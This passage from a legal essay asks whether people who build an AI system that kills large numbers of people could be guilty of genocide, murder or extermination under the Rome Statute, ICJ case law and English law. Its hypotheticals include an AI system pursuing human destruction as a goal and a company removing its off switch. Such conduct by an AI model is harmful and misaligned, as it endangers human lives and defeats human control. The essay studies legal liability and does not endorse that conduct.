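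Suppose the engineers have a genocidal purpose and their employer does not. Under the Rome Statute, a superior can be liable for subordinates' crimes. Greenawalt notes that the standard for civilian superiors, such as the head of a company, is "conscious disregard", which is harder to prove than the "should have known" standard for military commanders. An employer who ignored clear reports that his staff were designing a system to wipe out a people might be liable for the genocide even if he did not want it.

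If the engineer works for the regretful builder or the gambler, nobody has special intent on the purpose-based reading, so there is no genocide for her to be an accomplice to. A prosecutor might answer that the AI system had special intent because it pursued the destruction of humans as a goal, and that its builders foresaw that it might. This argument would resemble the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, with the machine as the participant who commits the foreseen crime. But Article IV of the Convention refers to "persons", so a court would first have to decide that a machine can be a person who commits a crime.

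### What a laboratory's conduct could prove

Suppose an AI system destroys a small people before someone shuts it down. The head of the laboratory that released it has not confessed, but he once said at a conference that human extinction would not be a tragedy, and he dismissed half his safety staff a year before the release. If a state ran the laboratory, the ICJ would need to find that intent to destroy the group was the only reasonable inference from the evidence. A criminal court trying the head of the laboratory would apply a similar rule.

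The claim would probably fail on these facts. The laboratory may have wanted to make money, and its scientists may have wanted to know whether they could build such a system. Many of them may also have expected it to cure diseases. Any of these aims explains the training, the dismissals and the release without anyone wanting a people dead. Greed and carelessness are reasonable explanations too. The remark at the conference does not show that the head was trying to cause anyone's extinction.

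Under the 2026 ruling, a state cannot defeat the claim merely by proving that it wanted profit or knowledge. But the claimant would still have to show that those motives could not reasonably explain everything the laboratory did.

In Myanmar's case, the soldiers' conduct helped to show this, because executing prisoners and attacking babies is no way to fight rebels. Most of what an AI laboratory does has no such feature. The exterminator and the gambler would buy the same chips, hire the same engineers and train their systems in much the same way. Some documents or acts would be much more revealing:

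- A training objective that rewards the system for reducing the number of living people and has no commercial or scientific use.
- Minutes in which managers reject an equally cheap and capable design because people would survive it.
- A plan that lists which nations the system will destroy and which it will spare. This would also help with the words "as such".
- An order, after the first deaths, to send the system after people who have fled. It would be the closest equivalent of the attacks on Rohingya who were running for the border.

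Other evidence is more ambiguous. A company might remove the off switch to stop hackers from disabling its product. A builder's essay praising machines would become part of the context, as hate speech did in Myanmar's case, but he might write the same essay whether or not he wanted people dead.

The source of the evidence also matters. Akin compares the Court's method with its earlier judgment in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. There the judges preferred evidence from the time of the events and from people with direct knowledge, gave particular weight to admissions against the speaker's interest, and were wary of material prepared for the lawsuit. By that standard, a private message the head sent during the project would usually be better evidence than a statement a former employee wrote for the trial.

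Almost all of this evidence would be in the laboratory's own files. If a state deleted them or kept investigators out, the ICJ could draw inferences more freely, as it did against Myanmar. Missing files would strengthen a claim that other evidence already supported, but could not by themselves show that the state wanted anyone dead.

Some people might argue that an industry can intend an outcome that nobody in it wants. Greenawalt recalls a similar argument from the Vietnam War, when an unofficial tribunal set up by the philosopher Bertrand Russell accused the United States of genocide. Jean-Paul Sartre conceded that the people responsible might not have been fully conscious of their intentions but insisted that the logic of American imperialism presupposed genocide. The philosopher Hugo Adam Bedau thought the case was weak under any theory of criminal intent. The lawyer Richard Falk found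 the charge implausible as a basis for prosecution but thought the United States might be liable in a looser political and moral sense.

Falk's distinction also applies to a race between AI laboratories. If their competition destroyed a people, it would be fair to hold the competitors responsible. But a criminal court has to find that a person had genocidal intent, and competitive pressure alone does not establish that.

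### Murder and extermination

A builder who lacks special intent could still be guilty of murder, because murder does not require him to aim at a group. In *R v Woollin*, which Ambos cites, the House of Lords held that when a defendant may not have wanted to kill, jurors may find the necessary intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain. Under a later Court of Appeal decision, they need not find it even then. An English jury could therefore convict the regretful builder of murder, but the gambler's 25% would be too low. Haque's broader standard, which includes extreme indifference to human life, might still cover the gambler.

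Extermination is an easier charge than genocide against someone who wants to kill everyone, because it does not require him to choose his victims by nationality. As a crime against humanity under the Rome Statute, it does require him to know that his act is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

The regretful builder could also have the state of mind for extermination. He is certain that people will die, which is enough for intent under Article 30, and he knows how many. He could reply that he never attacked anyone, because the Statute requires an attack "directed against" civilians and he targeted nobody. Judges might reject that argument because he knowingly released a system that would kill every civilian on Earth.

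At the ICC, the gambler would probably be guilty of neither crime. The judges there require virtual certainty, and he thinks there is a 75% chance that nobody will die.
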